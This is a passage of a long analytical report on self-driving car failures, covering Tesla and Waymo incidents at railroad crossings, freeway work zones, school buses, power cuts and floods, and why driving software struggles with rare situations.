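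The video shows FSD engaged and the train passing less than two seconds after the car crossed, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026). Electrek interprets the footage as showing that Brown pressed the accelerator while the car was crossing. Braking would have been safer if the car was still short of the rails when he reacted, since a car that has just pulled away can stop within a metre or two, but accelerating was right if it was already on them.

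Unlike in the West Covina failure, the car was already stopped. The software may have treated the flashing red light like one at an ordinary intersection, lost track of the gate, or responded to something else in view. Only Tesla's data could show which.

The most recent Tesla case is the only one in the group with a known FSD version. In late August, Lei Xing, a motoring journalist, posted a dashcam video of his Tesla approaching a crossing at 9 mph. The lights were flashing, and the train was both visible and audible. The car slowed but then tried to cross, so Xing braked. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Xing confirmed the car was running version 14.3.7, then Tesla's newest release. A car at 9 mph can stop comfortably in less than 5 metres, so it had enough room to stop. The software either failed to recognise the warning or planned to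 cross despite it.

### Waymo cars on tram tracks

All three Waymo cases involve light rail. Nobody was in the driver's seat in any of them, so there is no dispute about whether a human was driving, but it is still unclear why the cars behaved as they did.

The earliest incident is also the worst documented. A clip that spread online in early November 2025 showed a Waymo with passengers aboard, stopped on tracks in front of a waiting trolley. An unsigned article, *Self-driving Waymo stops in the middle of traffic in viral video*, describes the passengers telling a support agent that they were blocking a train. The agent replied that staff could "provide suggestions to the car" but that it drove itself. The trolley operator got out and tried to wave the car away. Because the trolley had already stopped, this was more a nuisance than an emergency, but the same exchange would have taken far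 too long if a freight train had been approaching.

On January 7, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove onto the light-rail tracks near Central and Southern Avenues and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out and ran, but the car stayed on the tracks. According to IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026), a bystander's video shows trains coming from both directions and then the car reversing down the tracks. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Goes Off The Rails Figuratively By Going On The Rails Literally In Phoenix* instead describes the car as continuing along the tracks towards a different train. There was no collision and no reported injury.

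Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technology at Arizona State University, called the Phoenix incident an edge case, and the particular mistake may well have been rare. But Waymo has driven more driverless miles in Phoenix than anywhere else, and a tram line is a fixed part of the street that a company can map in advance, unlike a fallen tree or a police officer directing traffic.

In November 2026 a driverless Waymo stopped on trolley tracks near the County Center/Little Italy station in San Diego. With the gates down and the lights flashing, it reversed through one of the arms, bending the gate and forcing a driver waiting behind the Waymo to back up. A witness said the trolley operator braked before the crossing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Light-rail systems* page. The database dates the incident to November 16, while The Machine Record gives November 17, the day the video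 spread.

Reversing was probably the right decision at that point, because it got the car off the tracks before the trolley arrived, but it also created a danger for the driver behind. The more serious error came earlier, when the car stopped on the tracks. It may have entered the crossing without room on the far side, the road ahead may have been clear at first and then blocked, or the software may have stopped for something it could not identify. The published summaries don't include the reason for the stop or how long it lasted.

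San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System said it was investigating. Neither register contains an explanation from Waymo, and The Machine Record's entry is based on press reports, with no regulator or court document. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials responded by asking for more control over driverless vehicles in their area.

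### Four kinds of failure

The cases fall into four groups, with some overlap, because a car can make more than one mistake at the same crossing.

| Kind of failure | Cases | How the danger ended |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, gate or train missed, or the wrong response to it | Camden; North Texas; West Covina; Texas, April 2026; Lei Xing, August 2026 | The car swerved in Camden; drivers braked in North Texas and August; the cars broke through the gate in the other two |
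| Stopped on the tracks | Reddit account; Waymo in the 2025 clip; San Diego | The Reddit owner's partner reversed; the trolley waited in the clip; the San Diego car reversed by itself |
| Track taken for a road | Woodland; Santa Monica; Sinking Spring; Phoenix | The Santa Monica driver found an exit; people got out in Sinking Spring and Phoenix |
| Bad escape | Phoenix | The car moved along the tracks without a collision |

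The table omits the robotaxi test ride because the report of it is too brief to classify. It doesn't list the San Diego case as a bad escape because breaking a gate is much better than waiting on the tracks for a train.

Each kind of failure calls for a different remedy. Better detection would help a car that misses a flashing light, but not one that stops for the light and then starts again because it applies the wrong rule. Mistaking a track for a road is the easiest failure to prevent with a detailed map, provided the car can locate itself accurately enough. Stopping on the tracks is mostly a planning problem.

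The table contains no case of a Waymo missing a lowered gate as it approached a crossing. Waymo's lidar and maps may explain this, but so may other differences. Its fleet is much smaller than the number of Teslas with FSD, it avoids some roads, and its passengers may not notice a late response that a Tesla driver would correct by braking. Three incidents are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

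### What Tesla has said and changed

Tesla states on its website that its features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous," Baio reports. The owner's manual requires a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel and describes a cabin camera that monitors attention. On this view, every Tesla case above that involved an owner was also a failure of supervision. Doty and several commentators on the Sinking Spring crash said much the same.

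The argument is sound about who is responsible, but it does not explain why the software missed the signals. It also relies on drivers to do something difficult at crossings. Brown said he had driven more than 40,000 miles with Tesla's driver assistance before it first failed him. A driver with that much good experience is less likely to be ready when a stationary car suddenly moves, and Brown reacted after one second of surprise, which is fast by ordinary standards.

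Tesla had apparently not commented on NBC's findings when Carscoops covered them. NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, told NBC that it had raised the crossing failures with Tesla. Its wider investigation of FSD also covers them. The closest Tesla came to a public fix was version 14.3, which it began to release the day after Brown's near miss. In the release notes, Tesla promised a 20% faster reaction time and better handling of "rare and unusual objects extending, hanging, or leaning into the vehicle path." Several observers took this to include crossing arms, although Tesla did not mention them.

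A release one day later was almost certainly not a response to Brown's case, since Tesla must have developed and tested it beforehand, but it could have been a response to West Covina or the 2025 reports. Lei's video shows that version 14.3.7 could still make a dangerous mistake at a crossing, but not whether such mistakes had become less common. The promised change would also do little for a car that ignored flashing lights before a gate was in its path.

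### How much the record can show

Nobody outside Tesla knows how many times FSD has stopped correctly for a train. Owners have little reason to post a video of a car waiting at a gate, while a near miss can attract millions of views. Baio found that more people seemed to praise FSD online than to complain about it, but general praise doesn't show how well the software handles crossings. Tesla claims one crash every 5 to 7 million miles with FSD, but it does not break that figure down by type of incident.

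The same number of online posts about FSD failures at railroad crossings could result from failure rates that differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a million Teslas each cross a railroad once a week with FSD engaged, and find the lights flashing on one trip in 108, as at the crossing with 20 trains a day described earlier. They would encounter flashing lights roughly 480,000 times a year. If FSD failed in one of every 1,000 encounters and one driver in ten posted about it, there would be about 480 failures and 48 posts a year. There would also be about 48 posts if FSD failed in one of every 10,000 encounters and every driver posted.

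The difference matters little to an attentive owner who brakes each time, but it would matter a great deal if the same software drove unsupervised. Even then, many failures would not cause a collision, because a car that ignores the lights when they first come on can cross well before the train arrives. Lei's and Brown's cases were more dangerous because the trains were already close.

There is also no good comparison with human drivers. They too ignore lights and stop on tracks, and federal collision statistics leave out most of their near misses. A fair comparison would need to count how often humans and software each encounter active crossings and how often each fails to stop.

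The videos show most clearly what a car did. When the screen also shows that FSD was engaged, as in Brown's and Lei's footage, the software was probably driving, though a driver's foot on a pedal can be hard to see. The Sinking Spring case has no such footage. In all of these cases, the vehicle's logs could show which system was on, what it detected and whether the driver touched the controls. They would also show whether the repeated failures share a cause, which would help determine whether one software update could fix them.

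## Where else do self-driving vehicles fail?

The crossing videos show what a car did but not why. Waymo has explained what its software did wrong in three other situations, filing a defect report with NHTSA for each: freeway construction zones, stopped school buses and flooded roads. These count as recalls in the United States, even though the company fixes the cars with a software update or new limits on where they drive, without taking them to a garage. The evidence on power cuts and emergency scenes is thinner and comes mostly from videos, local officials and company statements.

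### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, and by April 2026 its cars had driven into closed sections. In the first known cases, in Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five more on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An internal safety committee began reviewing the cases on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars respond to closures.

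On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove through gaps in a line of cones and into closed freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company did not name those hazards, but a vehicle close behind would be one example, because it makes hard braking risky. A planner that overrates that risk could choose to drive between two cones instead.

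Speed makes the problem worse. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second. If it responds in half a second and brakes at the comfortable rate used earlier for crossings, it needs about 140 metres to stop. If the cones are 30 metres apart (an illustrative figure), the car passes about one every second, and each gap is wide enough to drive through.

Waymo again restricted freeway driving on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The company began installing new software on June 16, began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and finished the update on June 29. It designed the update to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. At 40 mph, the same car needs about 56 metres to stop instead of 140. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned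 closures and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one.

On November 5, nineteen weeks after freeway driving resumed, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them, often so a crew can clear the road ahead. Potter reports that video of the incident shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

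The June update improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but Waymo describes this improvement as applying only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Police can run a traffic break on an open freeway without cones, so the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, a decision it announced six days later, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where people were working, as reported in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It also noted that the November incidents came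 after restrictions and corrections that followed incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

Waymo extended the pause to Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its freeway markets outside California. Potter counts this as the second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026. Waymo's timeline also includes the April restrictions, so the company had to limit freeway driving three times in seven months.

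The company replied that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents." The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety, because even if one incursion in four led to a collision, three in a row would still end without one about 42% of the time (0.75³). The word "isolated" is hard to reconcile with 16 incursions since April, most of them in groups on a single day.

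To get the order lifted, Waymo has to show that its driverless cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has set no timeline. Until the DMV lifts the order, Waymo can test on California freeways only with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. On an undivided road, this includes drivers coming the other way, because a child may cross in front of the bus.

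Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses as they should, then set off too early. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a rule against getting in the way of "priority vehicles," such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes calculated that the waiting Waymo was holding up the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

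The priority rule had caused no known trouble of this kind until new prediction software made it dangerous, even though the rule itself had not changed. Engineers who tested the software only on how well it forecast movement could have missed the effect on a car waiting for a bus.

Waymo noted that its cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. That lowers the risk, but no sensor on the car can detect a child hidden by the bus. A car passing at 15 mph that responds in half a second and brakes firmly needs about 8 metres to stop, and a child can step out from the front of the bus much closer to the car than that.

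The first event Waymo traced to this fault happened on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. By then Waymo had linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

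Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on November 20, lists 19 times that the company's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. The district's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In one case, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

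Five of the 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which, according to the district, Waymo said that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the update until November 17, so some of the cars may have had the old software, and the five violations do not prove that the update failed. Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

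Violations continued after every car had the update. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 by late January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. If both counts are complete, there were four more violations in nine weeks, compared with 1.5 a week before that. The winter holiday explains part of the drop, but the update probably helped too.

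One of the January violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in clear weather, an empty Waymo on a 35 mph street in Austin met a bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in its own direction. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another human driver passed. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car.

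Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with people. The incident also shows why the software fix could not be enough. The car stopped correctly, then drove on because a person more than a thousand miles away gave it a wrong answer. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a loading school bus, because a wrong "No" puts a child at risk and a needless wait only delays the car by about a minute.

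Another Austin violation followed on March 25, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. When the investigation opened, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous-vehicle safety, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

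On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the...* (2026).

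The finding shows that the problem continued after the fix, but not that the fix was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, while NHTSA's count covers almost a year after it. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymos illegally passed ten buses a month before the update and three a month after it. That would give 20 violations before and about 35 after, so most would have come after the update even though it cut the monthly rate by 70%.

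Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holiday, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's self-driving cars stopped at intersections, some long enough to worsen the traffic jams, and the company suspended service until the next day.

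In California, drivers must treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop. Waymo said after the outage that its software already applied this rule, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and the cars stayed stopped in the road until a worker responded.

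A small remote team works well when requests for help are spread out. If 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can handle 40 requests a minute, enough for a large fleet on an ordinary day. But if a power cut causes 300 cars to request help within the same minute, the last one waits about seven and a half minutes. Other drivers then get stuck behind it, and the jam can stop more robotaxis from clearing the intersections.

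Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests to human workers, which is a better remedy than hiring more workers who would be idle on most days. Only another large outage would test the change at full scale. The change also removes a human check, so the software has to be good at distinguishing a dark signal from one it has failed to detect.

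### Emergency scenes

At a fire or a crash, people can replace the normal traffic rules within minutes. A firefighter waves cars the wrong way down a street, a hose lies across the road, or a police car blocks the road at a green light. A robotaxi that cannot interpret the scene will usually stop, and it may then block the next fire engine.

In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department told state regulators that it had recorded 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work that year. Waymo and Cruise were both running robotaxis in the city at the time. Some cars had driven into taped-off scenes, and others had blocked fire engines. The department had no comparable count for human drivers, who also get in the way. But firefighters can shout at a human driver to move, which does not work reliably with an empty car.

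The most serious case in San Francisco involved a Cruise robotaxi on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car should have stayed where it was, although leaving the traffic lane is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition.

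Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour. California had already suspended its permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to a paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The state did so partly because the department believed that Cruise had held back the footage of the dragging. General Motors later stopped funding the service.

California has since written rules for emergency scenes. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can electronically order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The company's cars may not enter the area until the incident is over, Sierra Daily News reports. A company that ignores an order can lose its permit.

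These rules suit a fire that lasts an hour at one address, but they help less when an ambulance meets a robotaxi in a narrow street, where even a 30-second wait for someone to answer is long. They would have done little on Interstate 280, where the officers were moving with the traffic and had no time to draw a zone. In such cases, the car itself has to recognise and respond to the emergency vehicle.

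### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down instead of stopping. The flood swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Nobody was hurt.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that its cars might slow but not stop on higher-speed roads when they detected a lane that could be impassable. The company did not say why road speed made a difference. One plausible reason is that its planner treated a full stop on a fast road as dangerous, because a driver behind might not expect it.

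Water depth is hard to judge from a car. Cameras record only the surface, which looks much the same over 5 centimetres of water as over 50, and lidar pulses tend to bounce off smooth water away from the sensor. Small errors matter because cars can float in shallow water. A 2.2-tonne car with a floor area of 8 square metres begins to float when the water is about 28 centimetres above its underside (2.2 ÷ 8 = 0.275 metres). Its tyres lose grip before that, and a current can then push it sideways.

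A detailed map can help the software judge how deep floodwater is, because it records the normal height of the road. If the software can find the edges of the water, it can estimate the depth from how far the road dips between them. The estimate will be wrong if the flood has washed the road away, so stopping is still safer when the water might be deep.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. On the day of the incident, the company began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars able to stop for deep water. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy. Until the cars can stop for deep water on their own, the protection depends on forecasts, which can miss flooding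 from a sudden storm or a burst water main.

### What the failures have in common

In each of these situations, a driver has to stop following an ordinary rule because something temporary has replaced it.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | What replaces it | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway closure | Follow the lane at the speed of traffic | Cones and closure signs | Drove past the signs or between the cones |
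| Traffic break | Pass slower vehicles when there is room | Police vehicles holding traffic back | Tried to pass |
| Loading school bus | Do not hold up a bus | Flashing lights and a stop arm | Stopped, then drove on |
| Power cut | Obey the traffic light | An all-way stop | Waited for a remote worker |
| Flooded road | Keep moving on a fast road | Water that may be too deep | Slowed but kept going |

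A crossing with its gates down is similar, since the road is open to cars most of the day and closed for a minute or two when a train comes. A detailed map helps much less in these situations than in finding a tram track, because it records the road as it normally is.

Better sensors would solve only part of the problem. In San Antonio the software detected the water, and in Austin on January 12 the car stopped for the bus. Waymo's explanation for the original school-bus fault also concerns what the car did after it began to yield. In these cases the system had enough information to be cautious, but another consideration overrode that caution. At the Phoenix closures, however, the cars did not recognise the signs.

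The failures also repeat across the fleet, because cars with the same software and map are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. Human drivers make different mistakes, so only some of them enter a confusing closure. Suppose 200 cars pass each of 200 closures. If each human driver has a 1 in 200 chance of entering by mistake, about one car enters each closure. If the software handles 199 of the layouts perfectly and always fails at the last, the average failure rate is the same, but all 200 mistakes endanger the same road crew. Real failures are less uniform because traffic and light vary, but five Waymos entered Phoenix closures on one day and seven entered Bay Area work zones on another.

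One advantage of a shared fault is that the company can act on the first failure before other cars repeat it. Waymo did this after the San Antonio flood by restricting its fleet the same day. But in Phoenix, five more cars entered closures eight days after the first one did. The school-bus fault reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and the last cars did not get the update until November 17.

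## Why do systems that drive well on average fail in rare situations?

Most driving is repetitive, so a system can have a good average record and still handle unusual situations badly. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues found that 91.8% of a large sample of real driving consisted of keeping to a lane. When they trained a network with three cameras instead of one, it became 4–5% more accurate in turns and lane changes, but its average accuracy hardly changed because those maneuvers made up so little of the driving. Railroad crossings are rarer still, so failures there affect the average even less.

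### The long tail in numbers

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many driving situations that are each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they would occur about once every 10,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would meet about 400 of them a week, but any particular kind only about once every 25 weeks.

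Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring on average once every 100 million miles. Over the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by the end of June 2026, each kind would have come up 2.7 times on average, and about 660 kinds would not have come up, just by chance (e^−2.71 ≈ 0.066). Surprises would therefore be common, but examples of each kind would be scarce. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet about one surprise a year, almost always of a new kind, and would have to cope with it at the first attempt, as an automated driver would.

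Nobody knows how many kinds of rare situations there are, and the count depends on how finely one divides them. The overall share of difficult driving is easier to estimate. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's logs for situations such as construction zones, debris, flooded roads, and rails and cable cars at intersections. Automatic criteria selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that material, or roughly one in every 3,000 miles searched, spread over 11 categories.

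### Why rare events are hard to learn

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's settings, and applies the average change. Suppose each batch holds 1,000 examples, and one example in a million shows a car meeting a lowered crossing gate. Only about one batch in 1,000 then contains such an example, and averaging it with the other 999 examples in the batch reduces its effect.

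Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, name this problem and describe it mathematically. They prove that if a fraction *p* of the examples shows the critical event, the random variation in each training step is at least 1/*p* times what it would be if only those examples counted. For one example in a million, the variation is at least a million times greater, which obscures the useful signal. According to Liu and Feng, common methods for rebalancing lopsided data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical driving data often exceeds a million to 1. The problem gets worse as a system improves, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from.

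The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average to learning the critical event. Liu and Feng say this need only be roughly true, but for many driving tasks it may not be even roughly true. A network learns from ordinary traffic what people look like and how a car brakes, which also helps when a person steps out from behind a fallen tree. The theorem shows why learning a rare event from randomly collected driving is inefficient, but not how often a trained network will fail during one.

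Rare scenes, such as an overturned truck at night in the rain, tend to differ from the training data in several ways at once. A network can then be wrong and highly confident. Many classifiers score each category they were trained on and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the truck's pale roof scores 6 for "open sky", 2 for "bridge" and 1 for "vehicle" (illustrative figures), the usual formula gives e⁶/(e⁶ + e² + e¹), or 98%, for sky. The percentage only compares the listed categories and does not measure whether the network has seen anything like the object before, so the car may not slow down.

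### Does more data solve the problem?

The case for more data rests mainly on the size of Tesla's fleet. If 1.74 million cars with FSD each drive 10,000 miles a year, they cover 17.4 billion miles and encounter a once-in-100-million-mile event 174 times a year. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would encounter it about twice a year. Developers can also choose which data to train on instead of using a random sample. Liu and Feng describe Tesla's "shadow mode", which flags unusual moments by comparing what the software would have done with what the human driver did, though they found no published details of how well it works.

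Several studies support choosing data carefully. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen driving. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Feng co-wrote, proposes training in stages, each with a higher concentration of critical moments than the last.

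The largest measured gain comes from *OpenLongTail* (2026), which tested a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA in simulated rare events. The original model collided in 58.8% of them, while three versions with extra training collided in 11.1%, 0% and 0%. Judging by the percentages, though, there were probably only about 18 test scenes, so even a version that never collided could have a true collision rate of up to about 15%, which would be far too high on real roads.

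Training on random driving data improves systems much more slowly. Naumann and colleagues trained a simple network on up to 8,192 hours of driving and measured how far its predicted position was from the real one three seconds later. They estimate that reducing this error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000. A network with a larger image-processing part needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result, so network size and the amount of data both have to increase.

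For Tesla, 273,000 hours is not much. If each FSD car drives for half an hour a day, the fleet covers that in about eight hours, although the company still has to select, upload and process the recordings. Naumann and colleagues found a more serious limit when they let their networks drive in a simulator. The distance between failures stopped growing at about a kilometre once the training set reached 256 hours, even though prediction accuracy kept improving. One reason is that good human driving includes few examples of recovering from a mistake. A small steering error takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, where the next error is likely to be larger. These were small networks on two highway routes, so we can infer little about FSD from the one-kilometre figure, but the finding still casts doubt on whether copying more human driving is enough by itself.

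### Sensors, maps and written rules

Supporters of lidar and radar argue that a car should not have to recognise an object to avoid it. Lidar measures the distance to an overturned truck whether or not the software has a category for it. Sensors that work differently also tend to fail in different conditions. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. A map adds a source of information that does not depend on the weather.

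The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the sensors miss obstacles independently. If one obstacle in 10,000 appears in fog so thick that neither sensor detects it, the combined system misses at least one in 10,000, a hundred times more than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. Supporters of using only cameras add that lidar raises the cost of each car, that the software must decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree, and that maps go out of date. Cheaper cars also allow a larger fleet, which collects more data. People drive using mainly their eyes, so cameras should in principle provide enough information, though matching human eyesight and judgement is difficult.

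The record so far does not settle the dispute. Waymo's sensors and maps may have helped its cars at crossings, but did not keep the cars out of closed freeway lanes. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that decision-making has long limited self-driving cars more than perception has. Waymo's failures only partly support this, because its software detected the San Antonio flood but did not recognise the Phoenix closure signs.

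Written rules need no training examples. A programmer can write "do not enter a crossing unless there is room beyond it" once, and it applies to all 212,000 US crossings. Liu and Feng list similar methods among their remedies, since mathematical limits on what the car may do can lead to more defensive driving. But they note that the guarantees these methods provide depend on assumptions about how the world behaves, which are hard to check for events nobody has seen. A rule about gates also has no effect if the software has not detected the gate. Rules can conflict too, as when Waymo's rule against delaying a bus conflicted with the duty to stay stopped for it.

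Maps and rules are probably the most dependable remedy for hazards that engineers can describe and locate in advance, such as railroad crossings. They help much less with the thousands of rare events that nobody has thought to list.

### Models that reason in words

People usually learn to drive in less than 100 hours because they already know a lot about the world. Someone who has never seen a mattress fall off a truck still knows that it will not roll. Liu and Feng suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could give driving systems similar knowledge. Newer driving models of this type write a short explanation, such as "the right lane is closed, so I will slow down and move left", before they plan a path.

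NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that its model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it had 25% fewer close encounters and left the road 35% less often. It responded in 99 milliseconds, fast enough for use in a car.

Comparisons between developers are less clear. On Waymo's set of rare scenes, human experts rated possible paths out of 10, and the test scored each model by how closely its path matched the rated ones. Xu and colleagues report that the best model, Poutine, which reasons in words, scored 7.99. But two models without written reasoning scored 7.78 and 7.72, about level with one reasoning model at 7.74 and ahead of another at 7.56. Poutine's developers also used the test's scoring method as the reward in training, so reasoning may not explain its lead.

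Wagner and colleagues recorded 1,000 unusual scenes over two years and tested models on a subset they had set aside. On their scale, 10 means driving like an expert, 7 means driving at the wrong speed, 4 means taking a reasonable path but ignoring the navigation instruction, and 0 means crashing.

| Model | Reasons before acting | Score | Score with reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 5.10 |
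| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | |

The three best models all reason, but removing the reasoning made almost no difference to how well any of them performed. In 50–97% of scenes, depending on the model, the planned path also departed from at least one action the model had written that it would take. When Wagner and colleagues had a simple motion program carry out the stated actions instead, eight of ten models improved. The other two were the Alpamayo models, whose planned paths were better than the actions they had stated.

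Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, came to a similar conclusion by editing the text. For example, they replaced a reason to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the way was clear. Across four models, changing the text's meaning moved the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did.

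The better scores may therefore come from what these models learned in training rather than from the sentences they write while driving, so investigators should not treat a written explanation as a record of why a car acted. The training would still be useful on an unfamiliar road. Wagner and colleagues also scored planned paths without simulating how other road users would respond, so their results do not show how often the models would crash.

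### Why drivers stop watching

As long as software makes mistakes in rare situations, safety depends partly on a human backup. In a Level 2 car, better software can make the driver a worse backup. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, so one error gets through every 10,000 miles. If an update makes errors ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, one error still gets through every 10,000 miles. The psychologist Mica Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum", a term *Buzz Buzz* (2026) uses in its review of the research. The review also describes experiments by Merat and colleagues in which drivers looked less at the centre of the road and grew more tired as the level of automation rose.

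Road studies have found a similar effect. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) followed 29 people for four weeks in cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. By the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. This behaviour increased with experience in two of the three groups, while the third was highly distracted from the start.

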